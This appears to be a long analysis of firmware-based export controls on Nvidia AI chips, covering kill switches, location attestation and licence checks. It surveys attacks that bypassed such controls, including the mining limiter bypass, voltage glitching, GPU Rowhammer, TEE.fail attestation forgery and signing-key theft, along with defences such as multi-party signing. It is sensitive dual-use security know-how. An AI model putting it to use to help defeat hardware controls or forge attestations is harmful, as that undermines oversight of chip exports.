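The clause that CAIS Action Fund quotes to show that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches says only that the Act does not require them. Commerce could still impose one under its other powers, or a manufacturer could add one. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reads an earlier draft more generously. It says the draft barred features that could disable chips without due process, but left the questions of slowing chips down and collecting telemetry to a later study. Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, also plans a licensing bill, so the worry about later, stronger rules is reasonable.

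Another reply is that the single point of failure already exists. A thief with Nvidia's signing key could write firmware that stopped a chip or stole its data, and customers have lived with this risk for years. However, chip owners can currently refuse all firmware updates if they hear that the key has been stolen. FlexHEG's compulsory updates would remove that protection. A regulator's licence key would give attackers a second target, although a location check that used Nvidia's existing keys would not.

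Supporters would limit misuse by requiring several parties to sign each licence. This makes it harder to steal enough keys to forge one, but it doesn't help if the code that checks the signatures has a flaw. It can also create a new way to harm chip owners. If two-thirds of the regulators must sign, slightly more than a third can block everyone's renewals by refusing. Requiring signatures from several American agencies wouldn't reassure an Indonesian buyer who fears the US government itself. The Clipper chip's keys were split in this way, between two agencies of the same government. Signers from different countries might reassure the buyer, but the US would have to give up sole control of its own export rule.

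Supporters also compare chips with iPhones, which owners can locate and disable after a theft. Reber answered that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and CAIS Action Fund now quotes this in defence of location checks, which it says the chip's owner would control. Owner control works for location checks because a regulator can treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate, provided that the owner can't forge a reply. A licence would be useless if the owner could switch it off. The security objection is therefore weak against a small, signed location reply, and much stronger against a licence or anything else that can stop the chip.

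### Nvidia's change of position

In late September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were still seeking changes to the Chip Security Act, according to a Politico report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. On 30 November, Nvidia made its previously optional Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud providers. It also said it trusted Congress and the administration to set "appropriate limits" on which chips, and how many, may go to countries of concern, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. A Reuters report, published in The Standard as *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, called this openness to limits a notable shift.

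The reported terms include nothing that would disable a chip, so they do not affect Reber's objection to kill switches. They do undercut his insistence that tracking be optional, because Nvidia would be unlikely to require its customers to use the tool if it thought the tool would put them in serious danger. But it made the announcement a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from three House committees, so political pressure explains the timing better than any new finding about security.

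### Whether suspicion drives buyers away

Trade groups say mandatory tracking would discourage export deals and drive customers to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. DQIndia's comment article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look government-controlled. Six companies told congressional leaders that the effect on business would be the opposite, predicting "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

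These are forecasts, and it is unclear from the available sales figures how much suspicion of backdoors contributed to the fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero by August 2026, a year after the Chinese regulator's accusation. But American restrictions on the H20 had cut about $8 billion from one of Nvidia's revenue forecasts before the accusation, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, whatever it believes about backdoors.

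Smuggling suggests that many Chinese buyers are not very worried. In October 2026, Lava traced B300s to Chinese internet addresses. If the chips really were in China, their operators wanted Nvidia's chips despite their own government's warning. But those chips carried no mandatory licence, and buyers might think differently about a chip that could stop working.

Buyers elsewhere have few alternatives for now because, as CAIS Action Fund acknowledges, China can't make enough AI chips to meet world demand. Nvidia's new rule for foreign cloud providers may give the first direct evidence of whether customers leave when tracking becomes compulsory. That evidence will be hard to interpret in Malaysia and the other countries where Commerce began requiring export licences in the same month.

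## Has Nvidia's firmware held against the owners of its chips?

Supporters of firmware controls expect Nvidia's firmware to resist a hostile owner for long enough to be useful, and sceptics expect it to fail. Most of the evidence comes from products other than data-centre GPUs, and it favours the sceptics. Cryptocurrency miners regained the full speed of gaming cards that Nvidia had slowed, and researchers with cheap equipment took control of the boot process of an Nvidia chip that Tesla put in its cars.

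No publicly known attack appears to have run unsigned firmware on the security processors of a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. This is limited evidence of security, because the owners of those chips have had little reason to attack them. The firmware so far blocks little that owners want to do, and most of it is closed to outside researchers.

### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts

Besides the thousands of cores that do the computing, an Nvidia GPU contains several small processors that manage it. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) runs first. It starts from its boot ROM as soon as the GPU gets power, without waiting for the server's CPU, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The GPU then gets much of its firmware from the host, where it comes bundled with the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the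 GPU. The main steps are:

1. The FSP completes its own secure boot while the driver waits.
2. The driver places the other firmware in the server's ordinary memory and tells the FSP where to find a small first-stage image, the FMC. The same message contains the image's fingerprint, a signature and a public key.
3. The FSP checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the FMC.
4. The FMC copies a much larger program, GSP-RM, into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it. This program runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources and answers the driver's requests.

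In step 2, the host supplies the public key that the FSP uses to check the signature, so the check is useful only if the FSP also confirms that the key is Nvidia's. The FSP presumably compares the key with a value fixed in the chip, but the Linux documentation does not describe such a comparison.

On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the driver had to coordinate several stages of code on two processors. The newer design replaces this with a single message, which leaves fewer places for mistakes.

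Some boards also carry an external root of trust, the CEC1736 controller from the American company Microchip. Both this controller and the FSP's own boot ROM check the FSP's firmware. Nertney wrote that Nvidia introduced an external controller with Ampere to determine whether firmware was still valid or had been revoked. An owner can reach a controller on the board more easily than a circuit inside the GPU, but would still have to get past the boot ROM's check.

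Much of what outsiders know about the rest comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, studied the H100 by recording what the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver sent to the GPU, observing the closed parts indirectly, and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. In an earlier version, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), they included what they called "well-reasoned speculations" about components that their experiments couldn't reach.

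| Part | Role | How outsiders know about it |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | Root of trust inside the GPU; checks the FMC | Linux documentation describes its messages; its own code is closed |
| FMC and GSP-RM | First-stage image, and the program that runs most GPU management | The driver code that loads them is open; Nvidia releases the firmware only in a form that the chip can run |
| SEC2, a security processor | Probably produces and signs attestations | Inferred from patents |
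| CEC1736, where fitted | Checks the FSP's firmware from outside the GPU | An Nvidia engineer's account on the company's developer forum |

The entry for SEC2 is the least certain. According to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 handles attestation and has sole access to the device key, but an Nvidia presentation assigned attestation to the FSP. SEC2's role in start-up is also uncertain. According to the Linux documentation, it plays no part in starting the GSP on Hopper and Blackwell, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues found signs in the driver that it can do so from Blackwell onwards.

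Gu, Valdez and colleagues argue that security does not depend on which processor does the work, because both are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is reasonable for a customer who already trusts Nvidia. But a regulator who wants an independent laboratory to examine the code behind an attestation would have to know which processor's code to send.

The same researchers tested how much of the H100 the host can reach. They tried to read all 4,194,304 positions in the window through which the host sees the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the positions returned a value. With it on, only 1,042 did, or 0.02%. Nvidia doesn't publish what most registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it was harmless for the host to read those 1,042.

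Because the owner can switch confidential computing off, a licence check would need a similar barrier that stayed in place in every mode. The researchers also found that the host could read and alter some of the information sent with its encrypted commands to the GSP, which might let it reorder, repeat or drop commands. A licence counter would have to withstand this too. They observed secure boot but did not try to defeat it, so their work provides little evidence of how strong it is.

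### The cryptocurrency-mining limiter

The closest precedent for a licence check is a limit Nvidia placed on its gaming cards. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia made its new GeForce RTX 3060, on sale from 25 February, mine Ethereum at about half the speed it was capable of, and announced separate processors for miners.

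The driver checked for signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm and slowed the card when it found them. Nvidia said the limit also relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip. Editing the driver would therefore break the handshake, and signature checks were meant to stop miners from replacing the firmware.

The limiter failed in less than three weeks because of Nvidia's own mistake. In mid-March the company released a developer test driver, version 470.05, containing internal code that removed the limit on the RTX 3060 in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. Miners who used it didn't have to defeat the handshake, because the driver was genuine.

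In May 2021, Nvidia announced new versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 that limited mining speed, labelled "Lite Hash Rate", and revised the RTX 3060 to restore its limit. The many unlimited cards it had already sold stayed unlimited. Developers of mining software then recovered the new cards' lost speed in stages.

| Date | Event | Ethereum speed as a share of the card's full speed |
|---|---|---|
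| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's test driver removes the limit | Up to 100%, on the RTX 3060 in some configurations |
| May 2021 | Nvidia announces limited versions of other cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner gets round part of the limit | About 70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, releases software that it says removes the limit on nearly all models | 100% |

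By then, the thieves who stole Nvidia's internal data in February 2022 had also demanded that it remove the limiter. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia reportedly dropped the limiter from its drivers a month later.

The limiter lasted about fourteen months from the first sale to the full bypass, not counting the test driver. A licence check that lasted as long would cover less than two-fifths of the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI chip. The miners' attack was also the kind that hurts regulators most, because a few developers did the difficult work and everybody else downloaded a program.

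The mistake with the test driver could also happen with licensing, or with any other control that a manufacturer implements in signed software, because manufacturers need versions without the control for their own testing. Rollback protection would block a leaked version only if Nvidia had already raised the counter above it. A better precaution is to sign test versions with a key that only test chips accept.

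A licence check like Petrie's probably avoids the difficulty of telling mining from games, since it need not recognise the work a chip is doing. But some proposals would restrict certain kinds of work, such as training, and an owner could try to disguise that work just as a miner could try to disguise mining.

The main uncertainty is how the final bypass worked. NiceHash's and NBMiner's programs were also closed-source, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the software disguised the mining or switched off the limiter. The bypass is strong evidence against a firmware licence check if the software switched off the limiter, because the check would rely on much the same mechanisms, but weak evidence if it disguised the mining.

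Nvidia lost little when the mining limiter failed, since it had already sold the cards, but a law could make it pay for a failed licence check. Owners would also gain more from bypassing a licence check than miners gained from bypassing the limiter, because the miners' bypass only doubled the mining speed of a card that cost a few hundred dollars.

### Firmware that the cards should have refused

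The limiter depended on signature checks dating from 2014, when Nvidia's gaming GPUs began to include a security processor meant to refuse firmware that Nvidia had not signed. In August 2023, two hobbyists independently released tools that bypassed the restrictions. According to the hardware site TechPowerUp, the tools let owners load firmware they had edited on cards up to the RTX 20 series, which dates from 2018. Owners wanted this mainly to raise the power limits on their cards.

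On newer cards, up to the RTX 4090, the tools bypassed only the check that firmware matches the card, not the signature check. An owner could therefore install firmware that Nvidia had signed for another company's version of the card.

The newer cards are a better guide to data-centre chips, so this is partly good news for firmware controls. But the remaining weakness would matter a great deal for licensing. If Nvidia sold the same chip with a licence check in some countries and without one in others, an owner might be able to load the unrestricted firmware onto a restricted chip, because its signature would be genuine. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to record in each chip's fuses which firmware the chip may run, and make the boot ROM enforce it.

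A boot ROM can fail too. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) reported an attack on the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip used in Tesla's driver-assistance system and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system. By briefly disturbing the chip's power supply, the researchers ran their own code on it with the highest privileges, then copied out the boot ROM's code and the keys that decrypt later stages of the firmware.

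The equipment was cheap and easy to buy. The researchers needed about eight hours of automated attempts before the attack first succeeded, but could then repeat it in under ten seconds, and usually in under two. They warned that a small device soldered into the machine could repeat the attack every time the machine started. The research would therefore have to be paid for only once, and each further chip would need only a cheap part and some soldering. This case is much closer to the earlier $700 example than to the $13,950 one.

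Nvidia reproduced the attack and confirmed that it affected the Tegra X2 and earlier chips. The researchers said firmware updates could not easily prevent it, and Nvidia suggested physical measures for existing products, such as covering the sensitive parts in hard resin. Nvidia also said all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. It evidently already knew about the danger, because leaked code for a revised version of the older Tegra X1 included many of the usual defences, which the X2 lacked.

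It is unclear how much this implies about the H100, which is a later design with a different security processor. Its designers could also learn from the Tegra cases. But Nvidia puts sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of the H100's confidential computing, so it does not promise customers that the chip would resist this one.

### Limits in fuses, firmware and settings

The Tegra attack also shows that a limit set in a fuse can fail if the code that reads the fuse can be fooled. The researchers got in through a hidden bootloader, a program for starting the chip, which Nvidia kept for factory testing and disabled with fuses before sale. They made the chip behave as if it had misread the fuses, without altering the fuses themselves.

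A manufacturer can set a limit in three places, and an owner would attack each of them differently.

| Where the limit is | How it could change | What an owner would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored setting | Through a management command | Get permission to send the command, or get round the permission check |
| Signed firmware | By loading another signed version | Find a signed version without the limit, or a flaw in the one he has |
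| Fuses | Never, once written | Fool the code that reads the fuse, or alter the chip's circuits |

Data-centre staff can read or change a GPU's stored settings, which Nvidia calls "knobs", by sending commands to the FSP, without updating the firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation, these settings include error correction, confidential computing and the configuration of NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia GPUs. The GPU stores the values in a small memory and applies them when it next starts. If a limit on connections between chips were one of these settings, it would be useless unless the FSP stopped the owner from changing it.

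Firmware limits on graphics cards have failed when the manufacturer also signed or supplied firmware without them. In 2010, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 found that they could switch on its disabled computing units by loading firmware from the more expensive HD 6970, which used the same chip. The HD 6970's firmware could not have switched on those units if AMD had permanently cut them off on every HD 6950.

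In November 2022, Nvidia introduced the A800, a version of its A100 data-centre chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia had cut the chip's NVLink speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to stay below a threshold in the American export rules. It later made the H800, a version of the H100 with the speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. This suggests that the company used fuses or some other permanent change, but it did not explain the method.

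There is no well-known case of an owner restoring the missing speed, so these limits seem to have held. But owners could work around the slower links in their own software. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using methods adapted to the reduced speed. The limits also could not keep up with policy when Commerce changed its rules in October 2023 to require licences for the A800 and H800 too. Chips already in China kept working as before.

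Fuses suit limits that never change, but the allowance in an offline licence both falls and rises, so firmware or dedicated circuits have to do most of the enforcement.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

The most publicised recent attacks on Nvidia GPUs disturb their memory instead. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Rapidly rereading the same rows can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip bits there, including bits the attacker has no permission to access. Researchers call this Rowhammer, and for about ten years they studied it mainly in the memory attached to CPUs.

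Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that Rowhammer also works on an Nvidia GPU. They flipped eight bits in the memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and used such flips to sharply reduce the accuracy of AI models. They found no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU or on an A100, the data-centre chip that preceded the H100.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used the flips to take over the host computer. Their program, running with an ordinary user's rights on an A6000, corrupted the tables that record which parts of GPU memory each program may use. It could then read and change all of that memory, including other users' cryptographic keys. It also used flaws in Nvidia's driver to gain administrator rights on the host. The attack took less than 20 seconds, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

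GPUBreach worked even when the IOMMU, a hardware feature that restricts which parts of the server's memory a device can reach, was on. However, it assumed that the GPU's error correction was off. Error correction can repair one flipped bit in a small group of bits and detect two, and Nvidia recommended it as the main defence.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed how to defeat error correction. With error correction off, its improved method produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer. At that rate, two or three bits in the same small group sometimes flip together, which is more than the correction can handle. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack took four days to find usable flips and under two minutes to take control of GPU memory. The attackers could then gain administrator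 rights on the host.

| Attack | GPUs with bit flips | GPUs tested without any | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | A100, RTX 3080 | Ruined accuracy of AI models |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000, error correction off | None reported | Administrator rights on the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090, RTX 3080 Mobile, newer workstation cards | Administrator rights on an A6000 host with error correction on |

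In guidance published in August 2026, Nvidia stopped treating error correction as a complete defence and recommended combining it with the IOMMU, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a network that shares computing among research institutions. Nvidia also recommended data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory.

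These attacks are serious for a company that rents GPUs to strangers, but they matter much less to a regulator worried about the chip's owner, because the owner already has administrator rights. He can install any driver and read the host's memory without flipping any bits. He can also turn off error correction and the IOMMU, which are there to protect him.

A hostile owner, by contrast, can't sign firmware in Nvidia's name, read the device key, or change what the FSP and GSP do after they start. None of the three attacks showed a way to do any of this. They targeted tables, keys and AI models in GPU memory, and the driver on the host. So reports that an attacker can get "full control" of a server with an Nvidia GPU don't mean that he can forge an attestation or remove a licence check.

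The exception would be an owner who used bit flips to alter the firmware itself. The chip checks GSP-RM's signature when it loads the program into GPU memory, and Nertney wrote that hardware then prevents changes until the next reset. But Rowhammer gets around this kind of protection because it changes the stored charge without sending a write command for the hardware to block. If an owner could flip the right bits in a licence check after the chip had verified the firmware, the signature check would not catch the change.

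Nobody has publicly shown this on an AI data-centre chip, and there are reasons to think it would be difficult. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), unlike the workstation cards, and tests found no bit flips on the A100 or A30, which also use HBM. The newest versions of HBM add error correction inside the memory chips. But these tests used methods developed for workstation cards, and GPUThor's results came from improving a method that had looked weak a year earlier. Nvidia's notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

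## Can signing keys and device keys be kept secret?

An owner who obtained the right secret key would not need to flip bits or find a flaw in the firmware, because the chip would accept whatever he signed. His options would depend on which key he had.

| Key | Who holds it | What a thief could do | What the theft affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Chip manufacturer | Make firmware without a licence check or limits, which chips would run as genuine | Every chip whose boot code accepts the key |
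| Licence key | Regulator | Write unlimited licences | Every chip that checks licences against the key |
| Attestation authority's key | Usually the manufacturer | Certify chips that don't exist | As many invented chips as he likes |
| Device key | One chip | Sign reports in that chip's name | One chip |

Petrie gives a sample licence worth 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is about a week of computing at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A thief with the licence key could write the roughly 160 licences that one chip would need for three years, and do the same for all their other chips.

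The attestation authority certifies device keys. On Nvidia's GPUs, the root key signs a certificate for the GPU model, whose key signs a "provisioner" certificate, whose key signs a certificate for each chip. A smuggler with the provisioner's key could use an ordinary computer to answer a remote inspection of 2,400 missing GPUs with 2,400 valid signatures.

Nvidia also signs the reference list of approved firmware. Someone who stole the signing key for that list could add their own firmware to it, but they would still have to get the false list to the verifier.

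The manufacturer and the regulator can keep their keys in a guarded building, but a device key has to be stored in a machine that belongs to someone who may want to steal the key.

### The theft from Nvidia in 2022

In February 2022, an extortion group called LAPSUS$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed the theft of employee passwords and proprietary information, but not the amount, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022). The group had published about 20 gigabytes when HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* appeared. The files included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and the private keys needed to use them.

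Windows uses such certificates to confirm that a driver or program comes from Nvidia. Within days, criminals were using the stolen certificates to sign malware. The samples included Mimikatz, which steals passwords, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals often misuse, according to a report relayed by Dissent (2022), in *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates*. Both certificates had expired, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, although TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* called them valid. Windows normally rejects software signed with expired certificates, but it made an exception for some issued before 29 July 2015.

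Chip controls depend on the Nvidia key that the GPU's boot code uses to check firmware, not on the stolen certificates, which Windows uses to check drivers on the CPU. Malware signed with a stolen certificate could therefore get into a computer, but the leak didn't let anybody run altered firmware on a GPU. The thieves' demand that Nvidia remove its mining limiter also suggests that they didn't have the boot keys, since with those keys they could have signed firmware without the limiter themselves. This is weak evidence, because they would still have had to write that firmware.

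Nvidia appears not to have said publicly where it stores its private boot keys, how many employees can use them, or whether one person can sign a release alone. Its product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists "key revocation" among the chip's boot features, so the company has planned for having to retire a key. Nvidia has so much to lose that it probably guards the keys well, but a regulator who relied on them would want an auditor to confirm it.

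### A borrowed GPU report

Stealing a key from a machine in the attacker's possession is much cheaper than people thought. Researchers had previously estimated that equipment for reading the traffic between a server's CPU and its memory cost around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025 and presented in 2026, Chuang, Seto and colleagues read that traffic with equipment that cost under $1,000, mostly second-hand parts.

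Intel and AMD CPUs encrypt the memory of a protected virtual machine, a walled-off computer within a server, to keep the server's operator from reading it. But the encryption always turns the same data in the same place into the same scrambled text. Researchers used these repeated patterns to extract the key that signs attestations on a fully updated Intel server. With it, they could sign attestations for any computer. One forgery contained nonsense instead of software measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

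The result for AMD was narrower. On its newest servers, the researchers extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key the processor uses to sign attestations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explained that WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on current servers with DDR5 memory.

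The attack also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, although the researchers took no key from a GPU. Nvidia's confidential mode needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected software on groups of servers, calls this virtual machine the "attestation trust anchor". It collects the GPU's report and sends it to the customer along with the CPU's report. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own. The GPU's signature was genuine, but its report was not tied to the machine using it. The customer relied on the CPU's report for that connection, and the researchers had forged it. They then ran a notebook service and a chatbot interface with no protection, and both passed attestation.

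A GPU report on its own therefore shows a regulator only that a genuine GPU with approved firmware answered somewhere, not that this GPU did the work in question. An owner could keep a few compliant GPUs to answer for machines doing something else. This would be more useful for lying about what a machine is running than for hiding how many GPUs he has, because each GPU has its own identity and a regulator could notice the same identities recurring.

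Binding a report to a particular machine is hard. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine server's answers, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected systems already in use, including one that Meta built for WhatsApp. Gu and colleagues observed that the H100 and its driver agree on shared secret keys, which ties the two together. But a remote regulator can't see that exchange and has to trust the server's report of it.

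### Why "out of scope" doesn't help a regulator

In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice named after the attack, Intel repeated that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update could change how its current CPUs encrypt memory, so servers already sold will remain vulnerable until their owners retire them.

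This position makes sense for a cloud company's customers, who can rely on its guards to keep outsiders from physically tampering with the memory. But a government checking on the owner can't rely on guards who work for that owner. The vendors have not promised that their products will withstand physical attacks by the owner, so a regulator who relied on the products would be using them for a purpose the vendors rule out.

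Outsiders also can't tell which kind of owner they are dealing with. "We don't know where the hardware is," Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, said in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest verifying that a CPU is in a secure place, or accepting only CPUs on an approved list. This is awkward for chip controls, because their supporters want to use attestation to prove location. If the location check relied on the CPU's report, the check and the report would depend on each other. A reply signed by the GPU itself would avoid this circularity, provided that nobody can extract the GPU's device key.

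### Has anyone extracted a GPU's device key?

As of December 2026, no one has publicly reported extracting a device key from a data-centre GPU. Such a key should be harder to extract than the Intel key, which passed through memory modules that an attacker can reach with simple tools. The H100's device key is in fuses inside the chip.

In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues stole private keys from GPU memory in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The keys belonged to an encryption program running on the GPU, and each stayed in memory for less than a millisecond. This does not show that device keys can be stolen the same way, because a device key should never enter that memory.

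The more worrying result came in 2026, when a researcher called Kate disturbed the power supply of a CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card that uses the same silicon as Nvidia's A100, and wrote fuses that Nvidia had locked. The card's usable memory rose from 8 to 80 gigabytes, according to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, designed her circuit board, which suggests that such attacks may soon need less expertise.

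TechRadar did not report that Kate obtained any key, and writing a fuse is different from reading a secret one. But the A100 is a data-centre chip only one generation older than the H100, and the same kind of attack exposed the Tegra X2's firmware-decryption keys in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*. Kate's result also weakens the case for setting limits in fuses, because an owner may be able to change some fuses without altering the chip's circuits.

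An owner may not need to extract a key if he can corrupt what it signs. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that forges attestation reports on AMD servers using only software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The attack uses the motherboard's firmware, which the owner controls. AMD has published firmware updates, so verifiers can refuse reports from servers that lack them. Verifiers don't have this option against TEE.fail.

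### Modules, several signers and fresh keys

Companies usually protect important signing keys with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files but never releases the key. This makes the key hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer that sends files to the module can get their own files signed. In the SolarWinds attack, the company itself signed the altered update, so the attackers did not need to steal a signing key.

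Requiring several signatures, as Petrie suggested for licences, guards against this kind of misuse as well as theft. Suppose the Commerce Department, the chip maker and an independent laboratory each hold a licence key. Every chip stores the three matching public keys and accepts a licence with valid signatures from any two. A thief with one key can't forge a licence, and if one signer loses its key, the other two can still issue licences.

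Now suppose that thieves have a 2% chance of obtaining any given key in a year, and that each signer is out of action on 5% of days. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the signers as independent. With p as the chance for one key, the chance that thieves obtain at least two of the three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

which comes to about 0.12%. The same formula, with 5% for p, gives the chance that too few signers are available on a given day.

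| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can forge licences in a year | Chance that nobody can get a licence on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| One signer, one key | 2% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.0008% | 14% |

Requiring two of three signatures is better than relying on a single key, both for preventing forgery and for keeping licensing running. Requiring all three would nearly rule out forgery but would stop licensing about one day in seven. Much of the benefit of two of three disappears if the signers share a weakness. If all three bought the same module, and there were a 1% chance that thieves would find a flaw in it, the chance of forgery would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

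A firmware licence like Petrie's could check two signatures on existing chips, but it would still depend on the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, because a thief with that key could sign firmware that skips the licence check. To prevent this, the boot ROM would have to require a second signature on the firmware itself, which means a new chip. The external controller on some H100 boards doesn't solve the problem, because it presumably checks for Nvidia's signature too.

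Another defence is to give the chip a new attestation key for each firmware version. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's GPUs do this by mixing the chip's fused secret with measurements of the firmware:

attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)

If a flaw in version 5 of the firmware lets an owner copy the attestation key, the owner can sign reports as version 5 but not as version 6, because version 6 produces a different key. A regulator can then block the forged reports by refusing all reports from version 5. Tying keys to firmware versions in this way also limits what a thief can do with a stolen firmware-signing key. The thief's firmware would run, but its measurements would not be on the approved list unless the thief had also stolen the key that signs the list. This protection holds only if the code that measures the firmware is still genuine.

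Fresh keys don't help if an attacker reads the fused secret, because the key for every version can be calculated from it. They also don't help if the update leaves the flaw in place. The Intel server in TEE.fail was already fully up to date, so a new key would have been as easy to take as the old one.

### Revoking a stolen key

Nvidia can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, and a program checking one of its GPUs looks for revoked certificates through the company's online service. The program also replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, because a dishonest owner could have supplied a false one. If the service can't be reached, the regulator has to choose between accepting chips whose certificates Nvidia may have revoked and rejecting all chips, including those with valid certificates, until the service is back.

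If the provisioner's key leaked, Nvidia might have to revoke its certificate, which would cause all the genuine chips it covers to be rejected along with the invented ones. Nvidia could avoid this by checking each device key against a register of the keys it put into chips. It should be able to build one, because Nertney wrote that the company keeps the public half of each H100's key. The register would expose the smuggler's 2,400 invented GPUs, but not a copy of a real chip's key.

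The verifier does all of this, and an offline licence has no verifier. A chip that checks licences by itself must be sent notice that a licence key has been stolen, and its owner controls what reaches it. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so replacing it takes an update, which an owner with forged licences would not install. The regulator could only stop that owner from receiving new chips.

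A stolen firmware-signing key raises the same problem. The H100's key revocation feature may let Nvidia make a chip stop accepting an old key, but presumably only after the owner installs an update. An owner who disconnected his chips on the day of the theft could keep using the stolen key for as long as the chips lasted.

### Insiders and governments

People authorised to use a key, at the regulator or the chip maker, could also misuse it. A corrupt official could issue real licences to a smuggler's shell company, and chips would accept them. If each licence needed signatures from two separate organisations, a smuggler would have to corrupt someone at both. A public, uneditable log of every signature would help to uncover misuse later.

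Governments can demand keys that a smuggler would have to steal. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD "almost certainly" keep the root secrets of every CPU they make, and that the US government could obtain them with a national security letter, a demand for records that the recipient may not disclose. The post calls this speculative. Officials sent more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, but the laws behind them cover only certain records, such as telephone subscribers' details, so a demand for keys would probably need another legal basis.

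Governments have also tried to compel companies to use their signing keys. In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel a company to sign software.

Under an American export rule, Washington would worry mostly about other governments' power over signers or factories in their own countries. If signing required two of three signers, each in a different country, the system could withstand an order from any one government. Device keys are harder to protect this way, because each exists in only one place. If Nvidia destroys every copy of the H100's private keys outside the chip, as Nertney wrote, it has none to hand over. But a government could secretly order the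 company to start keeping copies, and neither the buyer nor a foreign regulator could tell from the finished chip.

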